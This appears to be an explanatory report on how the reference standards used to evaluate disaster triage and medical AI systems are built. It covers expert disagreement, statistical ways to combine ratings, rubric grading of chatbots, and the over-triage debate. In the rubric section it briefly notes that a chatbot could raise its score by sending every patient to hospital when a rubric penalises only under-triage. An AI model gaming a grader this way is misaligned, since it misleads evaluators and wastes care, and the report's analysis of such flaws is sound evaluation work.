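Hospital records show what happened to a patient, which depends on the care they received as well as the care they needed. If surgeons save nine of ten people who would otherwise have died, only one of the ten counts as an emergency under a standard based on death. In the German and Swiss study, 2 of the 40 severely injured patients without a trauma team died within 48 hours, compared with 24 of the 221 who had one. The lower death rate among the 40 may not mean they didn't need a team, because these were top-level hospitals where the same staff treated patients with or without a team call. Düsing and colleagues did not know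 whether a team would have helped. The two who died without a team were 90 and 95 years old and had severe head injuries. Crews may have missed how serious these injuries were, or the patients may already have had agreed limits on their treatment.

Standards based on treatment have a related problem, because a tag can help bring about the treatment that later makes the tag look right. Doctors may have a breathing tube ready for a patient with a red tag, while the same patient with a yellow tag might spend an hour under observation and never get one. Records also show no operation for a patient who needed one but died waiting.

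None of these standards accounts for how many other patients there were. Suppose two casualties need surgery within four hours. One has a ruptured spleen, which a surgeon can treat fairly quickly, and the other has wounds that would take all afternoon to treat and might still be fatal. Both patients are red if two surgeons are available, but if there is only one, the second patient may have to wait or get a black tag, although his injuries are the same. SALT allows for this by requiring responders to judge whether a patient is likely to survive with the resources available. Malik and colleagues left SALT out of their study because they could not reconstruct that judgement from a registry.

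The data include 29 children who belonged in the expectant (black) category. All 29 died, though 27 had been in intensive care. It was right to rush them to hospital on an ordinary day, but in a disaster with too few beds, it might have been right to send other children first. Anyone who uses ordinary patients to evaluate disaster triage has to choose between these answers, or record how much care was available and let the right category depend on it.

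*Injured patients who would benefit from expedited major trauma centre care* describes a standard that British experts wrote for everyday ambulance work. They based it on who would benefit from fast specialist care instead of on severity alone, and they excluded major incidents because treatment priorities may differ there.

### What the reviews found

Many studies do not identify their reference standard. Wisnesky and colleagues looked for it in 32 studies of START. They report in their text that 22 studies did not specify one, but their table lists 21. The table also lists nine studies that used expert opinion and two that used criteria based on patients' treatment. Five of the nine did not describe the experts or how they had reached agreement. All the studies except the two on the London bombings and the Placentia crash measured how well people applied START.

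The standards that researchers do report are often incompatible. *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* (Marcussen et al., 2023) covers 15 studies of realistic drills with actors. In seven, the researchers set the right answers themselves, and three did not explain where the answers came from. The other five each used a different source: a Delphi survey, a computer, three emergency physicians, records from a trauma registry, and the outcome expected from each patient's symptoms. Six of the 15 had possible conflicts of interest, mostly because an author had helped to develop the triage method. Marcussen and colleagues had planned to compare the methods' accuracy but decided that the studies differed too much for a meaningful comparison.

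*Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* (2022), an earlier review of trauma registries, compared two methods only where the same study had tested both. START caught 57.8% of critically injured patients in the studies that also tested a British method called Triage Sieve, which caught 34.8%. In the studies that compared START with a military version of the Sieve, START caught only 43.9%. Comparing methods within a study prevents such differences between studies from favouring one method. The choice of standard still matters, as the reversal between SALT and META shows.

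### The same standards in tests of AI

Each of these standards has a counterpart in tests of AI systems that give medical advice.

| Disaster research | Test of an AI system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injury score | A severity grade for the illness in each case | A severe illness is not always an urgent one |
| Treatment received | What doctors did for the real patient behind the case | Depends on local habits and resources |
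| Death | Whether that patient died | Successful treatment hides emergencies |
| The method's own rules | Whether the advice matches a written guideline | Cannot reveal a bad guideline |
| Expert definitions | Criteria that clinicians agree on before anyone sees the system's answers | Other clinicians might choose different criteria |

Triage can be checked against the treatment patients received or whether they died only if the cases come from real records, because invented patients have no outcomes. Tests that use vignettes therefore have to rely on guidelines, severity grades or experts.

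*Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, a 2026 test of 23 language models, used both written definitions and a panel to set the right answers. It defined five categories by the longest a patient could safely wait, from one day to 12 months. Four rheumatologists sorted 20 referrals separately and then agreed on the answers. For eight referrals they accepted either of two neighbouring categories, and a model scored a point for choosing either one. This is fairer than forcing the panel to choose, but it makes the test easier. Random guessing would average 28%, compared with 20% if every referral had a single right answer.

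## When experts disagree about the right answer

Experts who sort the same patients separately rarely agree on all of them. An evaluator who wants a single reference standard has to combine their answers, and the best way depends on why they disagree.

Sometimes one expert has made a mistake, such as misreading 34 breaths a minute as 24 and choosing yellow instead of red. Sometimes the case leaves out information. If a vignette mentions chest pain but not the patient's age, one doctor may picture a 25-year-old with a pulled muscle and another a 70-year-old having a heart attack. Sometimes the doctors have different values. Two doctors may agree that a patient has a 3% chance of a heart attack, but one sends her to hospital and the other doesn't, because they disagree about how bad a missed emergency is compared with a wasted bed.

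Adding experts helps only when the disagreement comes from mistakes, and only if the experts don't all make the same ones. The chest-pain vignette leaves out the patient's age, so ten more doctors would also have to guess it. The remedy is to state the age. A larger panel can show that 60% of doctors would send the woman with the 3% risk, but not whether they are right.

The votes alone don't show which of these causes led to a disagreement, so it helps to ask experts. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, reviewed the most uncertain cases in a set of skin photographs with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. Another check is to show the same expert the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement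 in HealthBench*, cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors each sort the same 100 patients.

| | Doctor B: emergency | Doctor B: not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: emergency | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Doctor A: not an emergency | 8 | 72 | 80 |
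| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 84 patients, which sounds good. But if each had picked 20 emergencies at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 patients: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% as emergencies and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% as non-emergencies. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

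Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Fleiss's kappa extends this to more than two raters. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria in a medical test as factual, procedural or a matter of judgement. The models agreed 80% of the time, but most criteria fell into one class, so chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. Kappa was therefore only (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.43.

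Kappa depends on how common emergencies are. If both doctors had called half the patients emergencies and still agreed on 84% of them all, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. Comparing kappas from studies with different mixes of patients is therefore risky.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. Suppose Doctor A had called 28 patients emergencies and Doctor B only 12, all of them among A's 28. They would again agree on 84 patients, with a kappa of 0.52, nearly the same as before. But A would be the more cautious doctor in all 16 disagreements, which suggests a difference in values rather than random mistakes. Anyone who reports a kappa should also publish the table of ratings it was calculated from.

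### Combining answers into one

The simplest method is a majority vote. It assumes that there is one right answer, that each expert is more likely than not to find it, and that the experts make their mistakes independently. If each expert is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time on a panel of three and 94% on a panel of five. But if a vignette is so misleading that each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time with three experts and 32% with five, so the bigger panel does worse. A majority vote also discards the margin, since three votes to two produces the same reference answer as five to none.

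The experts can instead discuss each case until they agree. One of them can point out that another misread the breathing rate, or that the vignette never gives the patient's age. This method relies on the best argument winning, but the group may defer to its most senior member. If the experts disagree about values, the consensus may show only who gave way. The Delphi survey behind Lerner's definitions reduced the pressure to defer by having the experts vote separately. A panel that meets should record each member's answer before the discussion and publish those answers alongside the consensus.

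A third method weights the experts by how reliable they seem. Dawid and Skene published a statistical model for this in 1979, and it doesn't need to know the right answers in advance. For a two-way decision it works like this:

1. Take the majority answer for each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each expert's answers with those guesses to estimate that expert's sensitivity and specificity.
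3. Use these rates, and the estimated prevalence, to recalculate the probability that each case is an emergency.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the model estimates a prevalence of 20%, a sensitivity and specificity of 95% for one expert, and a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70% for each of two others. The first expert calls a patient an emergency and the other two disagree. The odds of an emergency start at 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The first expert's answer multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and each of the other two answers multiplies them by 0.40 ÷ 0.70 = 0.57. The final odds are about 1.55, or a 61% probability of an emergency, so the model classifies the patient as an emergency despite the majority's answer.

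The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each case has one true answer, that the experts' errors are independent once that answer is fixed, and that an expert is as reliable on hard cases as on easy ones. Like a majority vote, it goes wrong when several experts share a misconception, because it rates them as reliable. It also treats a difference in values as a lack of skill. If one doctor deliberately sends more patients than her colleagues because she dreads missing an emergency, the model estimates a low specificity for her and gives less weight to her decisions to send patients.

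### Keeping the uncertainty

Stutz and colleagues kept a range of answers instead of choosing one. They tested AI systems that identify skin conditions from photographs, with 419 conditions to choose from. Several dermatologists had ranked the possible diagnoses for each case. These are the six answers for one difficult case:

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
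| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | – |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma or bruising | – |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

Melanoma is a dangerous cancer, while a haemangioma is a growth of blood vessels that is usually harmless. Earlier work on these photographs gave a diagnosis one point each time a dermatologist ranked it first, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third, and treated the diagnosis with the most points as the right answer. If tied diagnoses all get full points, haemangioma wins with 3.5 points to melanoma's 3.3, even though five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma.

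Two of the AI systems each gave three possible diagnoses for this case. Both included haemangioma, so both would count as correct, but only one included melanoma. Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities that fitted the dermatologists' answers, and checked how often each system's diagnoses included the most likely condition. The figure was 100% for the system that included melanoma and 70% for the other. With a different statistical model, the figures were 99% and 52%.

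The right answer was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. A system's overall accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which set of probabilities it was scored against, and the usual method of scoring against a single answer typically overestimated accuracy. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. This makes sensitivity hard to measure, because its denominator, the number of truly high-risk cases, is uncertain.

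This method requires an assumption about how much to trust the dermatologists. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so Stutz and colleagues tried a range. Asking more dermatologists would make the probabilities more precise, but a blurred photograph might still leave two diagnoses equally likely.

*Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023) found a similar problem with AI systems that list possible diagnoses. Researchers can adjust the length of the lists so that they contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. Lists adjusted to contain the majority-vote answer 72% of the time fell short of that target by an average of 10% when checked against the experts' individual opinions.

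A score may not measure skill at all when the reference standard is very uncertain. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may then do no better than someone answering at random. For example, if doctors are evenly split between two answers and the reference is the answer one of them happened to give, another doctor will match it half the time, the same rate as random guessing.

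### Accepting more than one answer

The panel can also list every answer it considers reasonable, as the rheumatologists did for eight of their 20 referrals. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without that option when researchers check AI graders, which are language models that mark the output of other AI systems. Researchers usually compare a grader's marks with people's and make everyone choose a single answer, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Two raters who both think a comment could be either may then give opposite answers, while two who see it differently may give the same one.

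The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests nine language models as graders on 11 rating tasks. A grader chosen for how well its single answers matched people's could perform 31% worse than one chosen by comparing sets of reasonable answers. On a toxicity task in an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small ranked best when Guerdan and colleagues compared sets and second worst when they compared single answers.

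The people in these datasets had given only single answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the sets those people would have chosen, under a range of assumptions. The results therefore show how large the problem could be, not its actual size. As a remedy, collecting both single answers and sets for just 100 items worked almost as well in the simulations as having complete sets. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible.

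Accepting more than one answer works only if experts can separate reasonable answers from unreasonable ones, even if they can't choose between the reasonable ones. If the panel accepts too many answers, the test becomes trivial. Giving full marks for any accepted answer can also hide an important difference between systems. Suppose a panel accepts either red or yellow for 50 patients. A system that tags them all red and another that tags them all yellow both score 100%, but the first would send 50 more people to the front of the queue. Evaluators should therefore record which acceptable answer each system chose.

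### What a faulty reference does to a perfect model

Even a good reference standard can make a perfect system look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are true emergencies, and an AI system classifies all 1,000 correctly. The panel that sets the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% compared with the truth.

| | Panel: emergency | Panel: not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
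| True emergency (AI sends) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not an emergency (AI tells to wait) | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The panel lists 135 emergencies and the AI sends 90 of them, so the AI's measured sensitivity is 90 ÷ 135, or 67%. The 45 cases counted as misses are all false alarms by the panel, and the ten people counted as sent needlessly are real emergencies that the panel missed.

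The panel mislabels only 5% of non-emergencies, but non-emergencies outnumber emergencies nine to one, so a third of the cases it labels emergencies are false alarms. With the same panel, the perfect system's measured sensitivity would be 95% if half of all cases were emergencies, and 27% if only 2% were. When emergencies are rare, reducing the panel's false alarms helps most. At the original prevalence of 10%, raising the panel's specificity to 99% would lift the perfect system's measured sensitivity from 67% to 91%, while raising the panel's sensitivity to 100% would lift it only to 69%.

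A faulty reference can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second AI system is as accurate as the panel, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If its errors are independent of the panel's, it sends 81 of the 90 real emergencies on the panel's list and about 2 of the 45 false ones, for a measured sensitivity of 62%. The perfect system's true lead of ten percentage points shrinks to five. But if the second system makes exactly the same errors as the panel, perhaps because its developers trained it on the same doctors' decisions, its measured sensitivity is 100%, compared with 67% for the perfect system.

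A second panel can recheck the cases where the AI and the first panel disagree, without knowing which answer is the AI's. It should also recheck a sample of the cases where they agree, because otherwise any errors the AI and the first panel share will remain hidden.

### Grading with a written rubric

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice gets several paragraphs rather than a coloured triage tag. Evaluators often mark such answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. One criterion might award points for telling the patient to call an ambulance. HealthBench, a large medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics that physicians wrote and an AI grader applies.

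Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where each case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could have come from chance. Treating every case as having two graders, as 94% did, gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. The physicians split more often on questions about emergency referral, at 25.8%.

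Missing information seems to explain some of this disagreement. Physicians had already labelled part of the test by the kind of uncertainty in each question. They were split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left something out, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer. So physicians may be able to agree on how a chatbot should answer a question even when medicine hasn't settled it.

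But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some physicians were consistently stricter than others, but this accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Most of the rest depended on the particular case, for reasons that Borgohain and Mariathas could not identify. No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't show how much of this was simple inconsistency.

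AI graders match physicians about as well as physicians match one another, but two graders that seem equally good can still give the same system quite different marks. *MeditronFO* (2026) measured agreement with physicians using macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" judgements. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. GPT-4.1, the grader OpenAI used, scores 0.709. Gemma marked one model's answers 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 had on the full test, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. The macro F1 scores cover only criteria that many questions share, and Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single question.

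A rubric can also miss errors that its writers never thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error into each of a set of answers written by OpenAI's o3 model, then marked the original and altered versions with the same rubric. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, wrong diagnoses, under-triage and over-triage. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered answers and judged in 80% of the reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

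Ties were the most common result on all three medical tests in the study. In HealthBench, the original answer beat the altered one most of the time for only three of the 13 error types. If a tie counts as half a win, the original answer won 60% of the HealthBench comparisons. A rate of 50% would mean that the rubric did not distinguish between the two answers at all.

Rubrics caught errors most often when a criterion mentioned the specific fact that had been changed. Rubric writers often anticipate under-triage and wrong treatments, but they can't list every dose or blood-pressure target that an answer might get wrong. The reviewers strongly agreed that errors in doses and numerical cut-offs could change a patient's care, but these were among the errors that rubrics caught least often. One altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and got the same score as the original.

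Most reviewers thought over-triage was unlikely to harm the patient, which is reasonable when considering one patient and nobody else needs the bed. But if a rubric deducts points for under-triage but not over-triage, a chatbot can improve its score by sending everyone to hospital.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. With a criterion added for each error type, the grader caught 86% of the over-triage errors and 91% of the invented evidence, but it also flagged real studies as invented. They then checked each claim against search results, using only pairs of answers that had tied. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors but also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

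### Matching a chosen person

When experts disagree because of their values, an evaluator can choose one person and test whether an AI system decides as that person would. In the Moment, a research programme on battlefield and mass-casualty triage, takes this approach. DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, noted when announcing the programme that two experienced commanders might decide differently in the same situation. DARPA (2023) planned to begin with triage in small military units and then move to mass-casualty events. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the contractors, reports that the second phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity.

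The programme describes a decision-maker by a few attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list the four that the evaluation team used:

| Attribute | How far the person gives priority to... |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Patients who are not to blame for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | Patients from the person's own military unit |
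| Personal safety | Their own safety when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Looking for more casualties over treating the ones already found |

An earlier set of triage scenarios, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), used six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of moral desert in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The ordinary AI system treated the thief first. When instructed to emphasize moral desert strongly, it treated the other person first.

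Kitware's system uses a language model to rate how strongly each option reflects each attribute. It then picks the option closest to a target, a set of values between 0 and 1 that describes the chosen person. Suppose the target is 0.6 for merit and 0.7 for affiliation. Treating a soldier from the medic's own unit who caused the accident rates 0.2 and 0.9, and treating a stranger who was hurt while helping rates 0.8 and 0.1. In straight-line distance, the first option is √(0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.45 from the target and the second is √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63, so the system picks treating the soldier.

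To test the method, *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) counted a choice as correct if its labelled values were closest to the target, and left out ties. In this example, treating the soldier would count as correct even if the stranger were bleeding to death, because neither attribute measures how badly anyone is hurt.

The programme's main outcome is trust, which Turek (2024) defines in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* as a person's willingness to hand difficult decisions to an algorithm. McVay and colleagues tested this with 64 military medical staff. Most were probably combat medics, since 52 of the 75 people recruited were. Each participant made a series of triage decisions, and the researchers compared these with decisions by several AI systems to get an alignment score. The participants then rated how much they trusted each system.

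Participants trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was weak (0.22 with one attribute and 0.23 with several), so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a system aligned with them and an ordinary one, they chose the aligned system 85% of the time. This strong preference doesn't show that they would have delegated the decision if they could have made it themselves. The team that reported these results included researchers from Kitware, which built some of the systems.

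A system that matches a medic's decisions can still be wrong. It also copies the medic's mistakes and prejudices, and the medic may trust it more because of them. Some of the attributes are hard to defend as grounds for triage. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another, which rules out favouring a medic's own unit.

Defenders can reply that the programme is meant for decisions on which competent experts disagree, where an ordinary accuracy score would just reward the majority's values. McVay and colleagues present alignment as an addition to competence, not a substitute for it. The reply works only if someone tests competence separately. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people routinely delegate to doctors and financial advisers whose values differ from theirs. A patient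 may sensibly prefer a skilled surgeon with different priorities to an unskilled one who shares hers.

A fair test would therefore start with cases that have a clear medical answer, and require the system to get them right whoever it is meant to resemble. It would get credit for matching the chosen person only on the remaining cases. Someone would still have to choose that person, and the medic, the hospital and the patient might each choose differently.

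## What over-triage and under-triage cost

When doctors' values lead them to different decisions about the same patient, they are often using different cost ratios. The cost ratio is the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary referral, so at a ratio of 20, one missed emergency is as bad as 20 unnecessary referrals. If researchers could measure the harm each error does, the ratio would be at least partly a matter of fact. Researchers in disaster medicine have tried to measure this harm, but specialists still dispute whether sending too many people to hospital causes deaths.

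### Deaths after bombings

The dispute began with *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988), which collected published reports on 220 bombings. The reports described the injuries of 1,339 survivors well enough to grade them, and 251 were critically injured. All 31 who later died were among the 251, which gives a "critical mortality" of 12.4%. On average, 59% of the people whom responders hospitalised or evacuated had no critical injury. Critical mortality was higher in bombings with more over-triage, which statistically accounted for 84.5% of the variation (r² = 0.845).

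Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, returned to the question with ten bombings or groups of bombings.

| Bombing | Critically injured survivors | Of whom died | Over-triaged | Over-triage rate | Critical mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford, 1974 | 22 | 0 | 2 | 8% | 0% |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 113 | 5 | 29 | 20% | 4% |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 52 | 5 | 31 | 37% | 10% |
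| Tower of London, 1974 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 47% | 10% |
| Birmingham, 1974 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 57% | 22% |
| Bologna, 1980 | 48 | 11 | 133 | 73% | 23% |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 75% | 33% |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 14 | 4 | 47 | 77% | 29% |
| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 79% | 25% |
| Beirut, 1983 | 19 | 7 | 77 | 80% | 37% |

The over-triage rate here is the share of people sent for immediate care who had no critical injury. Frykberg reports a correlation of 0.92, about as strong as in 1988. (He gives 56% for Buenos Aires, but his own counts make it 47 out of 61, or 77%. Correcting this raises the correlation to 0.94.)

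He explains that over-triage on an ordinary day wastes money and staff time, but after a bombing it can overwhelm a hospital. People with minor injuries usually arrive first and in large numbers. Doctors then have to find a few dying patients among them, and may find them too late.

None of the ten reports recorded any under-triage. So even if Frykberg is right about over-triage, we can't use the bombings to compare its harm with that of under-triage.

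### A simulated trauma system

Frykberg's paper also mentions contrary evidence from an earlier computer simulation, in which cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes. A more direct challenge came from *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, 2007), which simulated casualties one at a time. The model labels each casualty critical or non-critical, with an adjustable error rate, and treats them in trauma bays. Each bay has staff and an operating room, and can take another casualty when treatment ends. Critically injured patients become more likely to die as time passes, at rates taken from the trauma literature.

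In this model, a rise in over-triage could accompany more deaths, fewer deaths or a mixture, depending on its cause. For example, the team from the start of this report sent 16 of 20 emergencies to hospital along with 12 other people, so its over-triage rate by Frykberg's method is 12 out of 28, or 43%. Three quite different changes would each raise that rate to 60%.

| What changes | Emergencies sent | Others sent | Likely effect on critical mortality |
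|---|---|---|---|
| The team becomes more cautious | 19 of 20 | 29 of 80 | Falls if there is room for everyone, because the team misses fewer emergencies |
| 80 more people with minor injuries arrive | 16 of 20 | 24 of 160 | Rises if treatment places run short |
| There are half as many emergencies | 8 of 10 | 12 of 80 | Falls, because fewer critical patients compete for places |

A hospital that knew only the 60% could not tell which of these had happened. Hupert and colleagues found that deaths depended more on the number of critical patients per staffed treatment place than on over-triage, and suggested reporting that ratio instead.

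Frykberg and three other surgeons raised three main objections to the model in their reply, *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality? The Evidence Says "Yes"* (Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, 2008). Casualties in the model arrive in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens. It ties every trauma bay to an operating room, although few critical patients need surgery. And it sorts patients by START, a method meant for the scene of an incident and of little use at a hospital door. The surgeons also pointed out that real hospitals triage patients repeatedly and catch many errors at the second or third look.

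These are good reasons to doubt the model's exact numbers, but they don't restore the over-triage rate as a measure of danger, since a more realistic model would still have to distinguish a cautious team from a crowd of lightly injured people. Armstrong and colleagues also conceded that recent urban disasters tolerated over-triage better, though they did not know why. They found this after adding four events from 2001 to 2007 to Frykberg's graph, including the Madrid and London bombings and the Virginia Tech shooting. Herring and Herrmann (2010), in *Medical Response Planning and Triage for Mass Casualty Terrorist Bombings*, cite a study of the London bombings that likewise found high over-triage without high critical mortality.

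By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that "at some inevitable point, the system is overwhelmed", after which mortality among critical patients rises. In *Response to Armstrong et al* (2008), Hupert and colleagues accepted that extra non-critical patients can raise this mortality, but said the effect is nonlinear and depends on the number of critical patients per treatment bay.

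### Two rates that share a number

Another problem with the original correlation is that both rates depend on the number of critically injured patients, which can make them rise together even if over-triage harms nobody.

In a hypothetical bombing that injures 100 people, responders rush all of them to hospital, and three die of injuries that no hospital could have treated. If C of them were critically injured, the over-triage rate is (100 − C) ÷ 100 and critical mortality is 3 ÷ C.

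| Critically injured (C) | Over-triage rate | Critical mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 6% |
| 30 | 70% | 10% |
| 10 | 90% | 30% |

Over-triage and critical mortality rise together down the table, although over-triage could not have caused any of the deaths. The three rows could even describe the same bombing, since one researcher might count 50 people as critically injured and another, using a stricter definition, only ten.

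Statisticians have known since the 1890s that ratios can correlate because they share a number, but this objection seems to be missing from the published dispute. Neither side raised it in the 2008 exchange, and Herring and Herrmann's review doesn't mention it. Hupert and colleagues came close to raising it when they found that over-triage can change simply because the number of critical patients changes.

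The shared number could explain much of Frykberg's correlation, but probably not all of it. If exactly one critically injured person had died in each of his ten bombings, the shared number alone would still have produced a correlation of about 0.5, well short of 0.94.

The rest could have causes other than crowded hospitals. In Beirut, six of the seven deaths were among people rescuers reached and treated more than six hours after the blast. Frykberg notes that over-triage was unavoidable in Beirut and Cu Chi, because responders had to evacuate everyone over long distances, and that the delay contributed to the deaths. Distance would then have raised both rates, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because the correlation among the other eight bombings is 0.97. Building collapses, bigger explosions and differences in how hospitals defined a critical injury may also have contributed, but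 ten data points are far too few to separate these causes. Two of the ten rates each depend on a single death among three or four patients.

The mechanism is plausible, and both sides accept some version of it. The bombing data do not show how many deaths each unnecessary referral causes, a figure needed to calculate a cost ratio.

### The harm from missed emergencies

Evidence about under-triage comes mostly from ordinary accidents. The 2009 study *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* compared 219 under-triaged patients with 2,002 correctly triaged patients. Within 30 days, 19% of the under-triaged patients and 16% of the correctly triaged patients had died, a difference that could easily be chance. After adjustment for injury severity, the odds of death were 2.34 times as high for the under-triaged patients, with a plausible range from 1.59 to 3.43.

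If under-triage caused all of that difference, roughly one in ten under-triaged patients died because of it. That estimate may be too high, because severity scores leave out much that affects survival. For example, staff tend to miss serious injuries in old people who have had a simple fall, and these patients are more likely to die whatever the hospital does.

Other studies don't settle the figure. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, cites research in which the death rate was 30% among patients who met the criteria for a full trauma team but didn't get one, compared with 21% among those who did. In the German study's own data, none of the few under-triaged patients died.

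The Paris attacks of November 2015 are a rare case of heavy under-triage in a real disaster. Responders sorted casualties into two groups, absolute and relative emergencies. James, Yordanov and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the Mass Casualty Triage*, compared those decisions with an expert panel's reading of the full medical records. Of the 262 casualties with a recorded category, responders had under-triaged 35, or 36% of the true absolute emergencies, and over-triaged 13. Seven of the 337 people who reached hospital died, compared with 11 expected from their injuries, so James and colleagues found no detectable effect on mortality.

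With so few deaths, the study could have missed a real effect. Paris also had seven top-level trauma centres and ambulances staffed for intensive care, so a patient in the wrong group could still get good treatment. The Paris results do not contradict Frykberg's. James and colleagues give an over-triage rate of 8%, but they divide by everyone who was not an emergency. By Frykberg's method, the rate is 13 out of 74, or 18%. About 6% of the true emergencies died. These figures would put Paris near the bottom of his graph with Craigavon.

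### Tolerances are not prices

Trauma centres already work to official limits on both errors, but these limits are an unreliable basis for a cost ratio. The usual limit for under-triage is 5%, while the published figures for over-triage differ. Frykberg wrote in 2002 that trauma centres accept about 50% over-triage in order to reduce under-triage to zero, and Düsing and colleagues also used 50%. A helicopter study from Ancona, in *Abstracts of the ICARE 2023 77th SIAARTI National Congress* (2023), gives the American College of Surgeons' acceptable range as 25% to 35%. The College updated the 2022 edition of *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* in July 2025, and its website now also lists 2026 standards, so anyone who quotes "the College's limit" should say which edition it comes from.

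The 50% and 5% limits have different denominators, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless call. Suppose a hospital receives 100 severely injured patients and just meets both limits. It misses five, calls a trauma team for the other 95, and calls one needlessly for 95 more people. That is 19 needless calls for every missed patient. This ratio compares how often the two errors happened, but it doesn't measure how many extra calls it would be worth making to find one more patient.

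A second hospital with the same 100 patients finds all of them and makes 104 needless calls. Its over-triage rate is 51%, so it fails. Yet it finds five more severely injured people than the first hospital and makes only nine more needless calls, fewer than two for each additional person found. Nearly any reasonable weighting of missed patients against needless calls would favour the second hospital.

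Hospital practice is no better a guide to how the two errors should be weighed. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* found over-triage rates between 81% and 95% at four trauma centres, or roughly 4 to 20 needless calls for every child with severe injuries. Staff may think that avoiding one missed child justifies that many calls, or they may be following criteria that nobody has revised for years.

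### A false alarm costs more in a full hospital

Hirshberg, Scott and colleagues (2005), in *How does casualty load affect trauma care in urban bombing incidents?*, turned an American trauma centre's disaster plan into a computer model and tested it with simulated casualties based on 223 patients from 22 bombings, all treated at an Israeli hospital. The model scored each critical patient's care by who was on the trauma team and what facilities the team could use. Care stayed good up to a certain rate of arrivals, then deteriorated.

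| Conditions | Critical patients an hour before care deteriorates |
|---|---|
| Staff and facilities immediately available | 4.6 |
| The same, with 50% over-triage | 3.8 |
| The same, with 75% over-triage | 2.7 |
| Full disaster plan in operation | 7.1 |

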